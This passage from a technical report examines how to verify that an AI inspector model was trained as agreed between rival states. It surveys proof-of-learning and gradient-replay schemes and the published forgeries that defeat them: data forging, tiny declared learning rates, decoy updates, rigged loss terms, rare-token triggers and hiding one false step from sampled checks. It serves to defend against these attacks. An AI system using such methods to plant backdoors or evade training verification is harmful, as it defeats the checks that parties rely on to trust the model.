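This rule is poorly suited to catching tampering with an inspector. A batch with one planted example moves the weights about as far as any other batch, so its update is not especially likely to be among the largest. Fang and colleagues point out that verifying the large updates gives no evidence about the rest of the run unless an error elsewhere would show up among them. Selecting updates only by size doesn't ensure that it would. Jia and colleagues themselves noted that a trainer who knows Q could make Q large but genuine updates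 to draw the checks away, and suggested also checking some updates at random.

*SciCheck* (2026) combines spot-checks of committed checkpoints with statistics on the whole run. One statistic flags checkpoints that closely match those from exactly one epoch earlier, since a trainer who skipped work might fill the gap with copies. Adding a little noise to the copies defeats this test, so the scheme also needs the spot-checks. Such statistics could reveal skipped training but would probably miss a few examples planted in the training data.

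### What a tolerance lets through

Jia and colleagues set two main requirements for the use of computing resources. On average, verifying a record should use no more than training the model does, and forging one should use at least as much as training. They count a forgery as dishonest only if it uses fewer resources than honest training. That definition leaves out a state that trains the whole inspector but alters one batch, which is the case rivals care about.

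The protocol tests whether the trainer computed the replayed steps correctly, but only to within δ. On CIFAR-10, the error for a single honest step was about 0.07. If the verifier sets δ at twice that, the trainer can shift the weights by a further 0.07 at every step and still pass. About 1,000 such shifts in the same direction would add up to the distance between two unrelated models, and the run had 78,000 steps. Later training would probably undo some of the shifts, but a trainer who wants to give the inspector a blind spot needs to move the model much less than that distance.

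The distance also doesn't show where a change occurred. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) points out that the distance reduces all the weights to one number, so several different checkpoints can fall below the threshold. With ResNet-20, a distance of 0.07 could mean that every weight moved by 0.00013, which looks like rounding, or that a single weight moved by 0.07.

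Jia and colleagues suggest setting δ to the average size of a few training updates. That is far too loose for verifying an inspector's training, because if the trainer saves every step, it could skip an update of below-average size and the recorded weights would still lie within δ of the correct ones.

Fang and colleagues, whose team included all seven designers of the original protocol, examined whether a better tolerance, δ, exists. It must be large enough to accept a given share of honest steps and small enough to let through no more than a given share of forged ones. If the minimum for the first requirement is above the maximum for the second, no tolerance meets both. For example, suppose honest replays differ by up to 0.07 and a harmful change shifts the weights by only 0.03. A δ of 0.07 would accept the harmful change, but lowering it to 0.03 would reject many honest steps.

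They also found that a fixed tolerance can be too loose, because the noise depends on the weights and settings at each step. Their alternative grows and shrinks with the update:

δ = α · min(‖g‖, ‖g′‖)

where g is the recorded update, g′ is the replayed one, the bars stand for their size, and α is a constant. With α = 1, this tolerance stopped every attack known at the time, including their own. A trainer can no longer skip a step, since a recorded update of zero gets a tolerance of zero. But the two updates can still point in directions up to 60 degrees apart. That may be enough to frustrate a thief, but it leaves a hostile trainer a great deal of freedom. Fang and colleagues say that finding a provably optimal tolerance remains an open problem.

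### Comparing gradients instead of weights

*OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more sensitive test for training on ordinary hardware. The test is meant for companies that pay an outside provider to fine-tune a model. The customer fixes the starting model, data, settings and seeds in advance, much as rival parties would in a joint specification. The provider saves a checkpoint every *s* steps and commits to all of them before anyone knows which stretches of training a committee will replay.

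For each selected stretch, the check works like this:

1. A committee member replays the stretch from the provider's checkpoint and obtains its own final weights.
2. It computes the gradient on one agreed batch twice, once with its own final weights and once with the provider's.
3. It takes the difference between the two gradients for each weight and sorts these differences by size.
4. It reads off 23 points in the sorted list, from the 1st percentile to the largest value, and compares each with a limit. It does the same for the differences relative to the size of the gradients. If any value exceeds its limit, the stretch fails.

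The percentiles show whether many weights differ slightly or a few differ a lot, which a single distance can't show. The gradient indicates how much a difference in weights matters for the training task. For a small shift Δ in the weights, the gradient changes by roughly H · Δ, where H describes how the gradient changes as the weights change.

Su and colleagues set the limits by experiment. They train honestly for a short time, replay each stretch on several types of GPU, and record the largest difference for each weight. They then multiply percentiles of these differences by a safety factor of 3 to get the limits. Honest differences are usually largest early in training, so limits from a short initial run also hold later.

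They tested this on ten types of GPU, nine from NVIDIA and one from AMD, with two language models, an image classifier and an image generator. Even without the safety factor, limits based on the first 100 steps wrongly rejected at most 0.433% of the next 3,000 steps. With the factor, the highest rate of wrongful rejection was 1.1%, when they set the limits on one dataset and applied them to another.

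Small error rates add up when a verifier checks many stretches. With an error rate of 0.1% per stretch, an honest trainer has a 10% chance of failing at least one of 100 checks. At 1.1%, the chance is 67%. Rivals would have to measure the limits with the actual training data and settings, and agree beforehand on what happens after a single failure.

### How well the gradient test resists tampering

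Su and colleagues first tried four simple ways to cheat: leaving out a tenth of a batch, reusing an old gradient, calculating in a coarser number format, and altering the input data. The test caught every altered stretch that the committee replayed, usually by a margin of a thousandfold or more.

They then designed an attacker who knows the limits and stays just within them. At each of 100 steps, the attacker adds a small push towards a chosen wrong answer. They picked the easiest targets, cases in which the model only slightly preferred the right answer. With no check in place, the attack on the language model Qwen3-4B succeeded in 86% of cases. They also measured how often it succeeded against OVIG and against a test that uses the ℓ2 distance between weights, as in proof-of-learning:

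| Steps between checkpoints | 1 | 10 | 100 | 400 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2 distance, BERT (language) | 2% | 4% | 5% | 11% | 11% |
| ℓ2 distance, Qwen3-4B (language) | 0% | 5% | 13% | 31% | 100% |
| ℓ2 distance, ResNet-152 (images) | 60% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| OVIG, all three models | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The ResNet-152 result is a serious problem for any verifier who relies on weight distances. The attack usually worked even when the verifier could replay every step on its own. Ordinary accuracy tests would not have helped either. In a separate experiment of 10,000 steps, the attacker changed the classifier's answers for all ten chosen images, while its accuracy fell only from 93.14% to 93.06%.

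In the median case, OVIG limited the attack on Qwen3-4B to about 0.0014% of the push it needed. If the effect grew in proportion to the number of altered steps, 100,000 steps would reach only 1.4%. But Su and colleagues didn't test attacks of that length, and their attacker only adjusted the strength of a push in a fixed direction. A better attacker would look for changes that barely show up in the gradient.

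Such changes exist in principle. Many language models store separate input weights for each token. If a token doesn't appear in the agreed batch, changing its input weights doesn't affect what the model computes for that batch, so the two gradients match. A trigger built on a rare token could exploit this, and Su and colleagues don't report testing this. They limit their claims to changes that show up in the gradient and exclude attacks on the optimizer's state. A verifier who uses their method should therefore also compare the weights and optimizer state directly.

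In a modelled run of a million steps that fine-tunes a small part of Qwen3-4B, with 2,000 steps between checkpoints and 5% of the stretches replayed, the method adds 14.3% to the computation. It needs 46 gigabytes of storage, compared with 91 terabytes for a checkpoint at every step. By Su and colleagues' estimate, Srivastava and colleagues' rounding log would need over a thousand times as much storage as their method. However, at a 5% replay rate, a change confined to one stretch has a 95% chance of going unchecked. Su and colleagues rely on financial deposits to deter anyone from taking that chance and, like TAO, on a committee with an honest majority. Rival states would therefore have the same difficulties with both schemes.

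### Choosing a tolerance between rivals

If the parties can make training repeat bit for bit, they should still keep the log and the replay from checkpoints, but set the tolerance δ to zero. A nonzero tolerance is a fallback for when exact repetition isn't possible, for instance because one side uses chips that no reproducible software supports.

In such a case, the parties can find out during rehearsals whether any tolerance would work:

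1. Fix the checkpoint interval, the measure of difference and the permitted chips.
2. Train with a throwaway seed, replay stretches from the beginning, middle and end on every permitted chip, and record the largest honest difference.
3. Repeat some stretches with small deliberate changes, such as one replaced example or one altered label, and record the smallest difference these cause.
4. If the smallest deliberate difference is clearly above the largest honest one, set the tolerance between them. If the two overlap, shorten the interval or try a more sensitive measure, and repeat the test.

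Both sides should take part in these measurements, because whoever controls them can widen the tolerance. Su and colleagues assume an honest calibration and use the largest difference found on any device, so a single unusually noisy machine could widen the tolerance for the whole run. If one chip differs far more than others of its type, the parties should replace it and measure again. They should put the final tolerance in the joint specification before they draw the real seeds, so neither side can argue for a looser one after a failed check.

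## How training records have been forged, and what closes each gap

A verifier can still accept a false training record even when both sides have measured and signed the tolerance. Researchers have demonstrated this with *forged transcripts*, records that pass verification although the run did not happen as they describe. Each forgery exploits an assumption the verifier made, and a verifier who knows which assumption failed can add the missing check.

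Most of this research concerns people who steal models. The trainer of an inspector starts from a genuine training run, so a weakness that helps a thief may or may not help the trainer.

### A fixed tolerance accepts any step smaller than itself

Proof-of-learning accepts a replayed stretch of training if the verifier's weights end up within a distance δ of the recorded ones. Suppose δ is 0.10 and two neighbouring checkpoints in the record are only 0.02 apart. A replay that starts from the first and barely changes the weights ends about 0.02 from the second, so the stretch passes even though no training led from one to the other. A forger can therefore fabricate a series of closely spaced checkpoints from a random start to a stolen model, as long as each replay barely changes the weights.

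Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, altered the training images, too slightly for anyone to notice, until replaying the training on them barely changed the model. Each forged step took about 31 gradient computations, but the forgery needed far fewer steps than the honest run's 78,000. On CIFAR-10, forgeries of 1,000 to 4,000 steps passed and took less time than honest training. On CIFAR-100 the range was only 1,300 to 1,700 steps, though a faster version worked with 1,500 to 4,000. The method also worked on a slower GPU than the honest trainer's, and with images the honest trainer had not used.

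Zhang and colleagues also drew the starting weights from the correct distribution but arranged them so that the model began close to the stolen one. A test that checks only the distribution, such as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, does not detect this.

A more ambitious version failed. The forger trains normally for a while, then alters one batch so that a single step reaches the stolen model. When the forger used about as much computing time as an honest run, the mismatch on CIFAR-10 was 28% of the reference distance, compared with 3% for the honest record. Fang and colleagues could not make this version work either. They point out that a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers while an update to ResNet-20 has 270,000, so changing an image can produce only a tiny share of all possible updates. But a batch of 128 images has 393,216 numbers, so this count alone does not rule out the method.

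*Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues, raised two objections to the working version. First, as mentioned, it depended on letting the attacker choose a checkpoint interval of 100 steps. Second, the honest replay errors were about ten times smaller than in the original study, which suggested that the team had created and checked its records on the same machine.

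The first objection is fair as advice to verifiers, but it doesn't fully defend the original protocol. Jia and colleagues, who designed the protocol, had suggested one checkpoint per epoch, or every 390 steps, and Zhang and colleagues used a shorter interval. When Fang and colleagues later reproduced the forgery, it passed at the intervals Zhang and colleagues had chosen.

A shorter interval doesn't solve the underlying problem. Fang and colleagues found a simpler forgery that leaves the data unchanged and declares an extremely small learning rate in the record, so the weights barely change during the verifier's replay, whatever data it uses. The forgery passed on both datasets even when the verifier replayed every step with a tolerance of 0.8% of the reference distance. It needed no training and was more than 40 times faster to produce than the earlier forgery. Lowering the tolerance helps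 little, because the forger can place the checkpoints closer together, while honest trainers begin to fail the check.

### Scaling the tolerance to the update

The scaled tolerance from the previous section closes this gap. With α = 1, it equals the size of the smaller update. In the example above, the recorded update has size 0.02. If the replayed update has size 0.0001, the tolerance falls from 0.10 to 0.0001. The two updates differ by about 0.02, so the verifier rejects the stretch.

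Fang and colleagues stopped both forgeries with this rule. They also tested it on honest training with small steps, and a model trained with a learning rate 100 times smaller than usual passed in all five runs.

Zhang and colleagues had suggested a different repair, a tolerance that is looser early in training, when honest errors are larger, and tighter later. They conceded that a forger could respond by placing the later checkpoints closer together. The scaled tolerance avoids this problem because it depends on the updates, although nobody has proved it optimal.

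Rivals with a joint specification can stop both forgeries more directly. The verifier takes the learning rate from the signed formula and ignores the rate in the record. If the agreed rate moves the weights by 0.5 over the stretch, the replay ends at least 0.48 from the forged checkpoint. The verifier catches altered images even sooner, because their hashes don't match the manifest. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier who knows the dataset beforehand can easily defeat their method this way.

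Fang, Jia and colleagues recommended publishing only hashes of the data, partly to keep the data from forgers. That helps against a thief, but an inspector's trainer always has the data. Protection between rivals comes from the verifier having the data too.

Only a tolerance of zero also stops a trainer who shifts the weights slightly at each step.

### A predictable choice of steps lets the forger prepare them

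Jia and colleagues' verifier replays the Q largest updates in each epoch. Fang and colleagues tested this rule with Q = 5 against a forger who knew it. The forger produced five genuine but unusually large updates per epoch and filled the rest of the record with invented checkpoints. The verifier replayed only those five updates in each epoch and found nothing wrong. To detect the forgery, it would have had to check more than five updates per epoch.

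Fang and colleagues say nobody yet knows how to choose a few updates so that checking them would reveal an error anywhere in the run. They say this would require a better understanding of how updates in deep learning depend on one another.

A fixed learning rate would make it hard for an inspector's trainer to create decoys, but the trainer would not need them. It could see which genuine updates were largest and alter one of the others. Keeping secret how many of the largest updates are checked (Q) would not help much either, because a state could assume a high value or learn the real one through espionage.

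The better defence is to choose the steps at random after the trainer can no longer change the record:

1. The trainer sends the verifier the hashes of all checkpoints.
2. The verifier draws the stretches it will replay.
3. The trainer hands over the checkpoints at the start and end of each stretch.
4. The verifier checks them against the hashes and replays the stretch with the agreed data, code and settings.

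Fang and colleagues similarly argue that a forger who has to commit to all the data in advance must prepare a false batch for every step, and can't wait to see which ones the verifier asks for.

If only State B relies on the result, B can draw the stretches alone and keep them secret until the hashes arrive. If a third state also relies on it, that state needs to know that B didn't deliberately avoid an altered step, so all three can draw the stretches together, using the commit-then-reveal method they used for the seeds.

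A trainer who sees that the draw has selected an altered step may claim to have lost the checkpoint, so the agreement should treat a missing checkpoint as a failed check. This is fair to an honest trainer, who can regenerate a lost checkpoint from an earlier one if the run repeats bit for bit.

Random selection prevents the trainer from preparing for the check, but it can still miss an altered step.

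### Different data can give nearly the same update

The gradient of a batch is the average of its examples' gradients, so two batches with different contents can have almost the same gradient. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* used this to question whether a training record can ever show which data went into a model. A trainer who used a forbidden example could commit *data forging* by finding a batch without it that gives nearly the same update and recording that batch instead. For any tolerance above zero, the probability that such a batch exists approaches 1 as batches grow, provided that the original and replacement data come from the same distribution.

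Kong, Roy Chowdhury and Chaudhuri (2023), in *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?*, tested whether a company could use a forged training record to deny having trained on a particular image. For at least 98.8% of the training images in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, they produced a record that omitted the image and still counted as valid by their criteria. For CIFAR-10, another image set, the figure was 87.8%. They could not do this for outliers, which are images unlike the rest.

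If forged training records could deceive a careful verifier, State A could train the inspector on planted logs and submit a record that lists only the agreed logs.

*Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice* (Suliman, Halimi and colleagues, 2024) describes a disagreement over whether data forging can be detected. The researchers who developed data forging treated the small mismatches it leaves as indistinguishable from numerical noise. Baluta and colleagues replied that a verifier with the original hardware, software and seeds should get exactly the same weights, so any mismatch is a sign of cheating. They also proved that existing forging methods cannot produce an exact match. Suliman and colleagues consider it unrealistic to require an exact match when the original hardware is unavailable, but they note that the researchers who developed forging had never measured the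 numerical noise.

### Can a verifier tell a forged batch from noise?

Suliman and colleagues made that measurement on four models with between 1,601 and 5.7 million weights, which they trained on tables, images and text. They replayed each run ten times and recorded the largest honest error, then tried to forge batches from the same runs.

With 32-bit numbers, honest errors were at most about 10⁻⁶. When the forger had to replace a whole batch, the mismatch was at least 10,000 times the largest honest error. The same was true of float16, a 16-bit format. In bfloat16, a coarser 16-bit format, honest errors reached 6 × 10⁻⁴, and the forger's mismatch was only about 100 times as large.

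Replacing a single example is easier because the rest of the batch stays the same. With 32-bit numbers and batches of 2,000, the mismatch ranged from about ten times to nearly 100,000 times the honest error. With bfloat16 and batches of 100, it was sometimes no larger than the honest error, and at most about ten times as large. The swap was hardest to detect when the model already predicted the example well, because the small gradient of such an example contributes little to the update.

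Suliman and colleagues conclude that an informed verifier can detect existing data forging attacks, but they tested models far smaller than an inspector would be, and they used published search methods that a state might improve on. The forgeries also came closest to passing in a low-precision number format, which is the kind developers usually use to train large models faster.

A swap small enough to pass as noise changes the model very little in a single step, because the mismatch in a replayed step is the difference that the swapped example made to the weights. But a tolerance for noise lets a forger repeat such swaps over many steps, and the small changes could add up.

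Kong and colleagues' result on outliers may also help the verifier, because planted logs that contain a strange trigger would probably be outliers and therefore hard to replace. But a trainer could design planted logs to resemble ordinary ones, and the experiments covered only images.

Setting the tolerance is hard when the two sides use different chips. Suliman and colleagues give the example of a verifier who measures honest errors of about 10⁻⁸ on an RTX 4090 graphics card and sets the tolerance there. An honest trainer using a Tesla V100 may produce differences of up to 10⁻⁶ and fail the check. If the verifier raises the tolerance to 10⁻⁶, a forged record can deviate a hundred times as far and still pass.

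### Why exact replay settles the matter for an inspector

With a tolerance of zero, a forger would need a different batch that gives exactly the same update. For simple networks, Suliman and colleagues write this requirement as a system of equations and find that it can have infinitely many solutions. Few of these are usable, because an image can contain only whole pixel values from 0 to 255 and must have a valid label. Suliman and colleagues suspect that finding a usable solution is computationally infeasible even for very simple models, but have not proved it.

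Rivals don't have to wait for a proof, because only the weights matter for an inspector. If B starts from the agreed state, runs the agreed batch and gets A's weights down to the last bit, A's weights are the ones the specification prescribes, even if A secretly used another batch to get them. In a copyright dispute, by contrast, it matters whether the company used a particular book, even if another book would have led to the same weights.

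### Steering a genuine run towards chosen weights

A forger could also try to carry out every training step genuinely, but choose the data so that training ends at the desired weights. Replaying such a record would reveal no errors. Fang and colleagues tried three ways of doing this, starting from new random weights and aiming for those of a stolen image classifier.

The researchers first looked for training images that would move the forger's model closer to the stolen one. They found none, either at the start or after 200 epochs, so reordering the images was unlikely to help. They then created artificial data for the purpose, but reducing the distance to the stolen model usually raised the training loss, and vice versa. Finally, they let the forger combine genuine updates in whatever proportions brought the model closest to the stolen model. The distance shrank steadily but was still large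 after as much computation as an honest training run uses.

Fang and colleagues believe that no method of this kind that takes little compute exists today, though they cannot prove that none is possible. Their result protects rivals less than it protects the owner of a stolen model, because a thief has to reach one exact set of weights, while a hostile trainer can use any of the many sets that contain the right blind spot. Shumailov and colleagues made a backdoor from clean images, which shows that choosing the data can be enough to create such a blind spot. The parties should therefore fix the data order and the seeds even if they plan to replay every step.

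### A rigged program passes when the verifier runs it too

*Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (Chang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) includes a forgery that, unlike those above, changes the training program itself. The forger adds a term to the loss function that pulls the weights towards a chosen model, so training on real data reaches that model quickly. A verifier who runs the same program gets the same weights, so neither a scaled tolerance nor an exact comparison reveals the forgery.

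Jia and colleagues' protocol forbids such programs. Chang and colleagues doubt that a verifier can enforce the ban if the trainer supplies only an executable file, because the extra term is hard to find in one. Rivals can avoid this problem if the verifier's own experts read the loss function and the optimizer in the signed source code, and the verifier then runs only its own build of that code.

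### What a secure scheme needs

Chang and colleagues criticise earlier work for relying on intuition and repairing schemes one attack at a time. They argue that designers should first state what a forger can and cannot do, then look for a feature that separates honest records from every forgery within those limits. They assume a forger who has the finished model, the training data and all the settings, including the seed, but wants to spend less than an honest trainer would.

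The feature they settle on is how strongly the checkpoints depend on the data. In an honest run, the data drive every update. In a forged one, the checkpoints depend partly on the stolen model. Chang and colleagues express this with *mutual information*, written I, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For forgeries that use real data but a rigged procedure, they prove under their assumptions that

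I(D; T) > I(D′; T′)

where D and T are the data and checkpoints of the honest run, and D′ and T′ are those of the forged one. It should therefore be easier to reconstruct realistic data from honest checkpoints. The verifier tests this without seeing the training data:

1. It searches for a small set of artificial examples that would move the model from checkpoint to checkpoint as the record shows.
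2. It trains several new models on these examples.
3. It measures their accuracy on real test data. If several parties claim the same model, the one whose record gives the highest accuracy wins.

Chang and colleagues compared honest records with seven forged ones for each of three image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. With the largest artificial sets (500 images for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for CIFAR-100), the honest record's accuracy was always between 1.07 and 1.41 times that of the best forgery, which was usually the one with the rigged loss function. With smaller sets, a forgery often scored higher, and in the worst case the honest record reached only 54% of the forgery's accuracy.

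A 7% lead is a small margin for a decision about an arms agreement. Chang and colleagues say that their implementation still lacks a strict security proof and that it would be harder to apply to large language models. The test also compares several competing records to pick the most credible, whereas rivals would have only one record of the inspector's training to judge. If someone planted a few hundred examples in the training data, the model would still have learned from that data, so its record would probably look genuine.

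The approach is more useful to rivals than the test. The rivals' specification should state what they assume about the trainer, including that it may spend more than the honest run cost. If the rivals share the data, they can also check the data by comparing hashes, whereas Chang and colleagues can only estimate whether the data are realistic.

Chang and colleagues also show why statistics on the checkpoints are no substitute for replay. They forged a record against an earlier scheme that checks six such statistics without seeing the training data. With five epochs between checkpoints, the forged record matched the honest one on five of the six statistics. The sixth, the largest distance between neighbouring checkpoints, was supposed to be smaller in honest records, but it was 0.021 for the honest record and 0.019 for the forged one.

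### Which defence excludes which forgery

In the table, the specification fixes the learning rate, the data order and the seeds. The entries for bitwise replay apply only to the steps the verifier replays.

| Forgery | Does the specification exclude it? | Does bitwise replay exclude it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered examples that barely move the model | Yes, if the verifier also checks the data against the manifest | Yes | Harmful examples that both sides approved |
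| Starting weights arranged close to a chosen model | Yes, both sides compute them from the joint seed | No, replay starts from the weights in the record | Hidden behaviour in an existing base model, if the parties use one |
| Tiny steps with a tiny declared learning rate | Yes | Yes | Small shifts at each step, if the parties allow a tolerance |
| Genuine large updates that draw the checks away from false ones | Only the artificially large updates | No, if the trainer can predict which steps the verifier will replay | Altered steps that a random draw misses |
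| Other data with nearly the same gradient | No, the trainer can use one batch and report another | Yes | Single swapped examples, if the parties allow a tolerance |
| Genuine steps on data chosen to reach certain weights | Yes, if it also fixes the data | No, every step is correct | Influence over the data before both sides sign |
| A loss function that pulls towards a chosen model | Yes, if it also fixes the source code | Only if the verifier builds the program itself | Flaws in a compiler, library or chip that both sides use |
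| Invented checkpoints with plausible statistics | No | Yes | False checkpoints in stretches that nobody replays |

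## How many steps to check, and how to tell which data were used

The verifier has to replay more randomly drawn steps when the trainer needs to falsify fewer of them, and a trainer who wants to corrupt an inspector may need to falsify only one.

### The chance of catching a false run

Suppose a run has T steps, m of them are false, and the verifier replays n steps chosen at random. A single check misses the false steps with probability 1 − m/T. All n checks miss them with a probability of about (1 − m/T)^n, so the chance of finding at least one is

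P ≈ 1 − (1 − m/T)^n

In a run of 100,000 steps with 1,000 false ones, each check of a random step has a 99% chance of missing the false ones. The chance that 300 checks all miss is 0.99^300, or about 5%, so the verifier catches the false run about 95% of the time. If only one step is false, even 1,000 checks have only a 1% chance of finding it.

The formula is approximate because it lets the verifier draw the same step twice. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *ReplayAudit*, give the exact version for draws without repeats:

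P = 1 − C(T − m, n) / C(T, n)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. For a fine-tuning run of 200 steps with 10 checks, it gives 5.0% for one false step, 22.8% for five and 40.9% for ten. The approximation gives 4.9%, 22.4% and 40.1%, so it is close enough for planning.

The table shows the chance of detection in a run of 100,000 steps.

| False steps | 300 checked | 1,000 checked | 10,000 checked | 50,000 checked |
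|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3% | 1% | 10% | 50% |
| 10 | 3% | 10% | 65% | 99.9% |
| 100 | 26% | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1,000 | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

If m of a run's T training steps are false and m is large, the verifier needs to check about 3T/m steps for a 95% chance of finding at least one false step. The smaller m is, the more steps it has to check. To have the same chance of finding a single false step in a run of 100,000 steps, it has to replay 95,000 of them.

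### Why one false step can be enough

The steps after a false one can still pass a check. Suppose State A stops after step 61,803, trains a copy of the model on planted logs, and records the result as the output of step 61,804. It then continues training honestly from those weights. All the later weights are wrong, but as Xia and colleagues point out, each later step still follows correctly from the one before. State B could replay every step from 61,805 to the end and find no mismatch.

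A has to keep the change fairly small, because B can measure how far the weights moved between checkpoints and would notice a jump. But a small change may be enough, since one batch can hold hundreds of examples and a small number of documents can plant a backdoor.

B's chance of catching false steps also depends on how it groups its checks. The sample specification has a checkpoint every 100 steps, so a run of 100,000 steps has 1,000 stretches. If B replays ten whole stretches, it covers 1,000 steps and has a 1% chance of catching a lone false step, the same as if it checked 1,000 separate steps. But if A packs 1,000 false steps into ten stretches, B will miss them all about 90% of the time by replaying ten stretches, and would almost certainly catch one by checking 1,000 separate steps. Separate checks take more work, because somebody has to start from the nearest checkpoint and regenerate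 the state before each chosen step. A verifier who replays whole stretches should therefore calculate its odds from the number of stretches it replays, rather than the number of steps they contain.

Low detection rates can still deter some cheats. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes audits of companies that fine-tune models they keep secret. In its example, a provider alters 10% of 1,000 blocks of computation, and a customer who checks 1% of the blocks catches the provider about 65% of the time. A single detection permanently destroys trust. The argument applies to a company that cheats to save money, because it has to skip a lot of work to save much.

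An inspector's trainer isn't trying to save money, so it can limit itself to one false step. If the chance of detection is 1%, Cankaya's condition for deterrence requires the loss from getting caught to be more than 100 times the gain from cheating.

### Choosing suspicious steps

Xia and colleagues tried to make each check more useful by focusing on unusual steps. Their system ranks the steps by two figures that the trainer reports, the change in the loss and the size of the weight update. It picks 80% of the steps to check from the top 15% of the ranking and the rest from the whole run.

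They altered five steps in each of six runs of 200 steps, using a model with 7 billion parameters. The top 15% of steps contained 9 of the 15 where they had multiplied the learning rate by four, but only 1 of the 15 where they had skipped the update. They then timed a complete audit on a smaller model, with enough checks to give at least a 90% chance of drawing an altered step. Targeting cut the time by 49% and 67% in two tests with altered learning rates, but raised it by 38% for skipped updates.

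They could set these numbers only because they knew which steps they had altered, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A hostile trainer can also choose to alter a step that looks ordinary, so targeting has much the same weakness as replaying the largest updates. Rivals can add targeted checks to a random draw but shouldn't make fewer random checks to fit them in.

More usefully, the design lets any third state recompute which steps B had to check. The verifier takes the first value that a public source of random numbers publishes after the trainer has sealed the record, and hashes it with a fingerprint of that record to seed the draw. Su and colleagues similarly mix the trainer's commitments into the seed. The trainer must be allowed only one sealed record, or it could submit several and keep the one whose draw suits it.

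### A seed that depends on the data

A sample can easily miss a single false step, so rivals need either a full replay or checks that take little enough compute to apply to the whole run. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) made a first attempt at such checks in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*. They aim for *proof-of-training-data*, a protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. Unlike proof-of-learning, it should also stop forgers who use more compute than an honest trainer. Choi and colleagues hope that countries that distrust each other could use it to inspect a finished model.

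The trainer first computes a seed from the data:

s = H(H(d₁) ∘ H(d₂) ∘ … ∘ H(dₐ) ∘ r)

Here H is a hash function, d₁ to dₐ are the training examples, ∘ joins two strings end to end, and r is a 32-bit number that the trainer chooses. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data.

Changing one bit of one example changes the seed and therefore the order of all the examples. A trainer who wants an example to push the weights in a particular direction doesn't know what the weights will be when the run reaches it. The trainer also can't substitute another dataset afterwards, because the new dataset would require a different order, which the checkpoints wouldn't match.

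The number r lets a developer run several experiments on the same data, but it also gives a hostile trainer about 4.3 billion seeds to choose from. Rivals should replace it with the seed they drew together after signing the data manifest, which gives the same protection without letting the trainer choose the seed.

### How recent data leave a trace

Choi and colleagues then use a side effect of training. For a while after a model has trained on a text, it predicts that text slightly better than similar texts it has never seen. They measure this extra fit as

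M(d, W) = average loss on unseen examples − loss on d

for an example d and a checkpoint W. The unseen examples come from the end of the data order, which the trainer sets aside and never trains on. If the average loss on them is 3.20 and the loss on d is 3.05, the extra fit is 0.15.

In their experiments, the extra fit to each stretch of data was on average highest at the checkpoint immediately after that stretch, and then faded. The verifier can therefore test a claim about a stretch by calculating how much M rose between the checkpoints just before and after it. Calculating this rise, written ΔM, requires only running the model, not training it.

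One test checks whether the trainer used the data in the stated order. The verifier finds the median ΔM for examples drawn from the whole dataset, then counts how many examples from the stated stretch lie above it. If the trainer used some other order, about half should lie above it. If 70 out of 100 do, the probability of getting a count that high by chance is about one in 25,000.

Another test estimates how much of a stretch the trainer left out. It uses the value of ΔM that only 10% of the unseen examples fall below. Examples that the trainer left out should behave like unseen ones, so if it left out half the stretch, at least 5% of the stated examples should fall below that value. If only 0.5% do, the trainer can have left out at most about 5% of the stretch.

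Both tests need only a small sample. With 1% of the examples in each stretch, they add about 1.3% to the computation used in the original training. The verifier uses the tests, together with the validation loss and the distance between checkpoints, to decide which stretches to retrain. It also retrains a few random stretches, because a trainer who added data everywhere would raise all the distances equally and no stretch would stand out.

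### Attacks on the memory tests

Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, for 18,000 steps and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps. They also tested published checkpoints of Pythia models with 70 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters.

One attack joined the start of one GPT-2 run to the end of another after the ninth checkpoint. The weights jumped at the join, and the extra fit to earlier data broke off there. A second attack was meant to hide such a jump by filling the gap between two real checkpoints with weighted averages of the two. This could keep the validation loss smooth, but the averaged checkpoints didn't show the usual extra fit to the data the trainer claimed to have just used. The same pattern appeared with the largest Pythia model.

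The estimate also detected missing data. For GPT-2, it distinguished an honest stretch of training from one with 5%, 50% or 95% of the data removed. It also worked for the two larger Pythia models, but for the smallest one it was too loose even when no data was missing.

Added data were harder to find. Choi and colleagues trained GPT-2 on 50% more text of the same kind during one stretch, or on 5% more from a different source, a collection of program code. The memory test showed no difference in either case. But the additions moved the weights further than usual, so the verifier knew which stretch to retrain, and retraining it exposed them.

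These results appear as plots with no stated detection rates, so a verifier can't use them to calculate the chance of catching a cheat. The extra fit also weakens near the end of training, when the learning rate is low. In the smallest Pythia model it had almost disappeared by the last checkpoints, but in the largest it was still clear. This is encouraging for an inspector, which would be even larger, but nobody has tested the method on one.

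### Why a small addition escapes

The memory test works only on texts the verifier has. If the trainer secretly adds 500 planted logs, B can't measure the model's fit to them because it doesn't know what they contain. B can then check only the distance between checkpoints, which 500 examples hardly change.

A stretch in the GPT-2 experiment contained 1,000 batches of 491,520 tokens, or 480,000 texts of 1,024 tokens each. Suppose the trainer replaces 500 of these texts with planted ones. This omits 0.1% of the stretch, while the smallest omission tested was 5%. A verifier who samples 1% of the original texts would draw 4,800, of which about five would be omitted ones, too few to stand out.

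Choi and colleagues say their method doesn't address small additions of data and can't yet detect backdoors inserted this way. They also name small direct changes to the weights and temporary reductions in the learning rate as possible ways around it. Because of these gaps, the method can't replace exact replay for an inspector.

It could be useful for a different task if the parties start from an open model whose published training history they can't replay exactly. The Pythia results show that they could still check the published data order against the published checkpoints. This would reveal a largely invented history, but it wouldn't detect a few planted examples.

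### Training Witnesses

Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, record every step as it happens and replay a few on the trainer's own machine. They wanted readers of machine-learning papers to be able to trust claims about training without repeating it. For each step, their program does the following:

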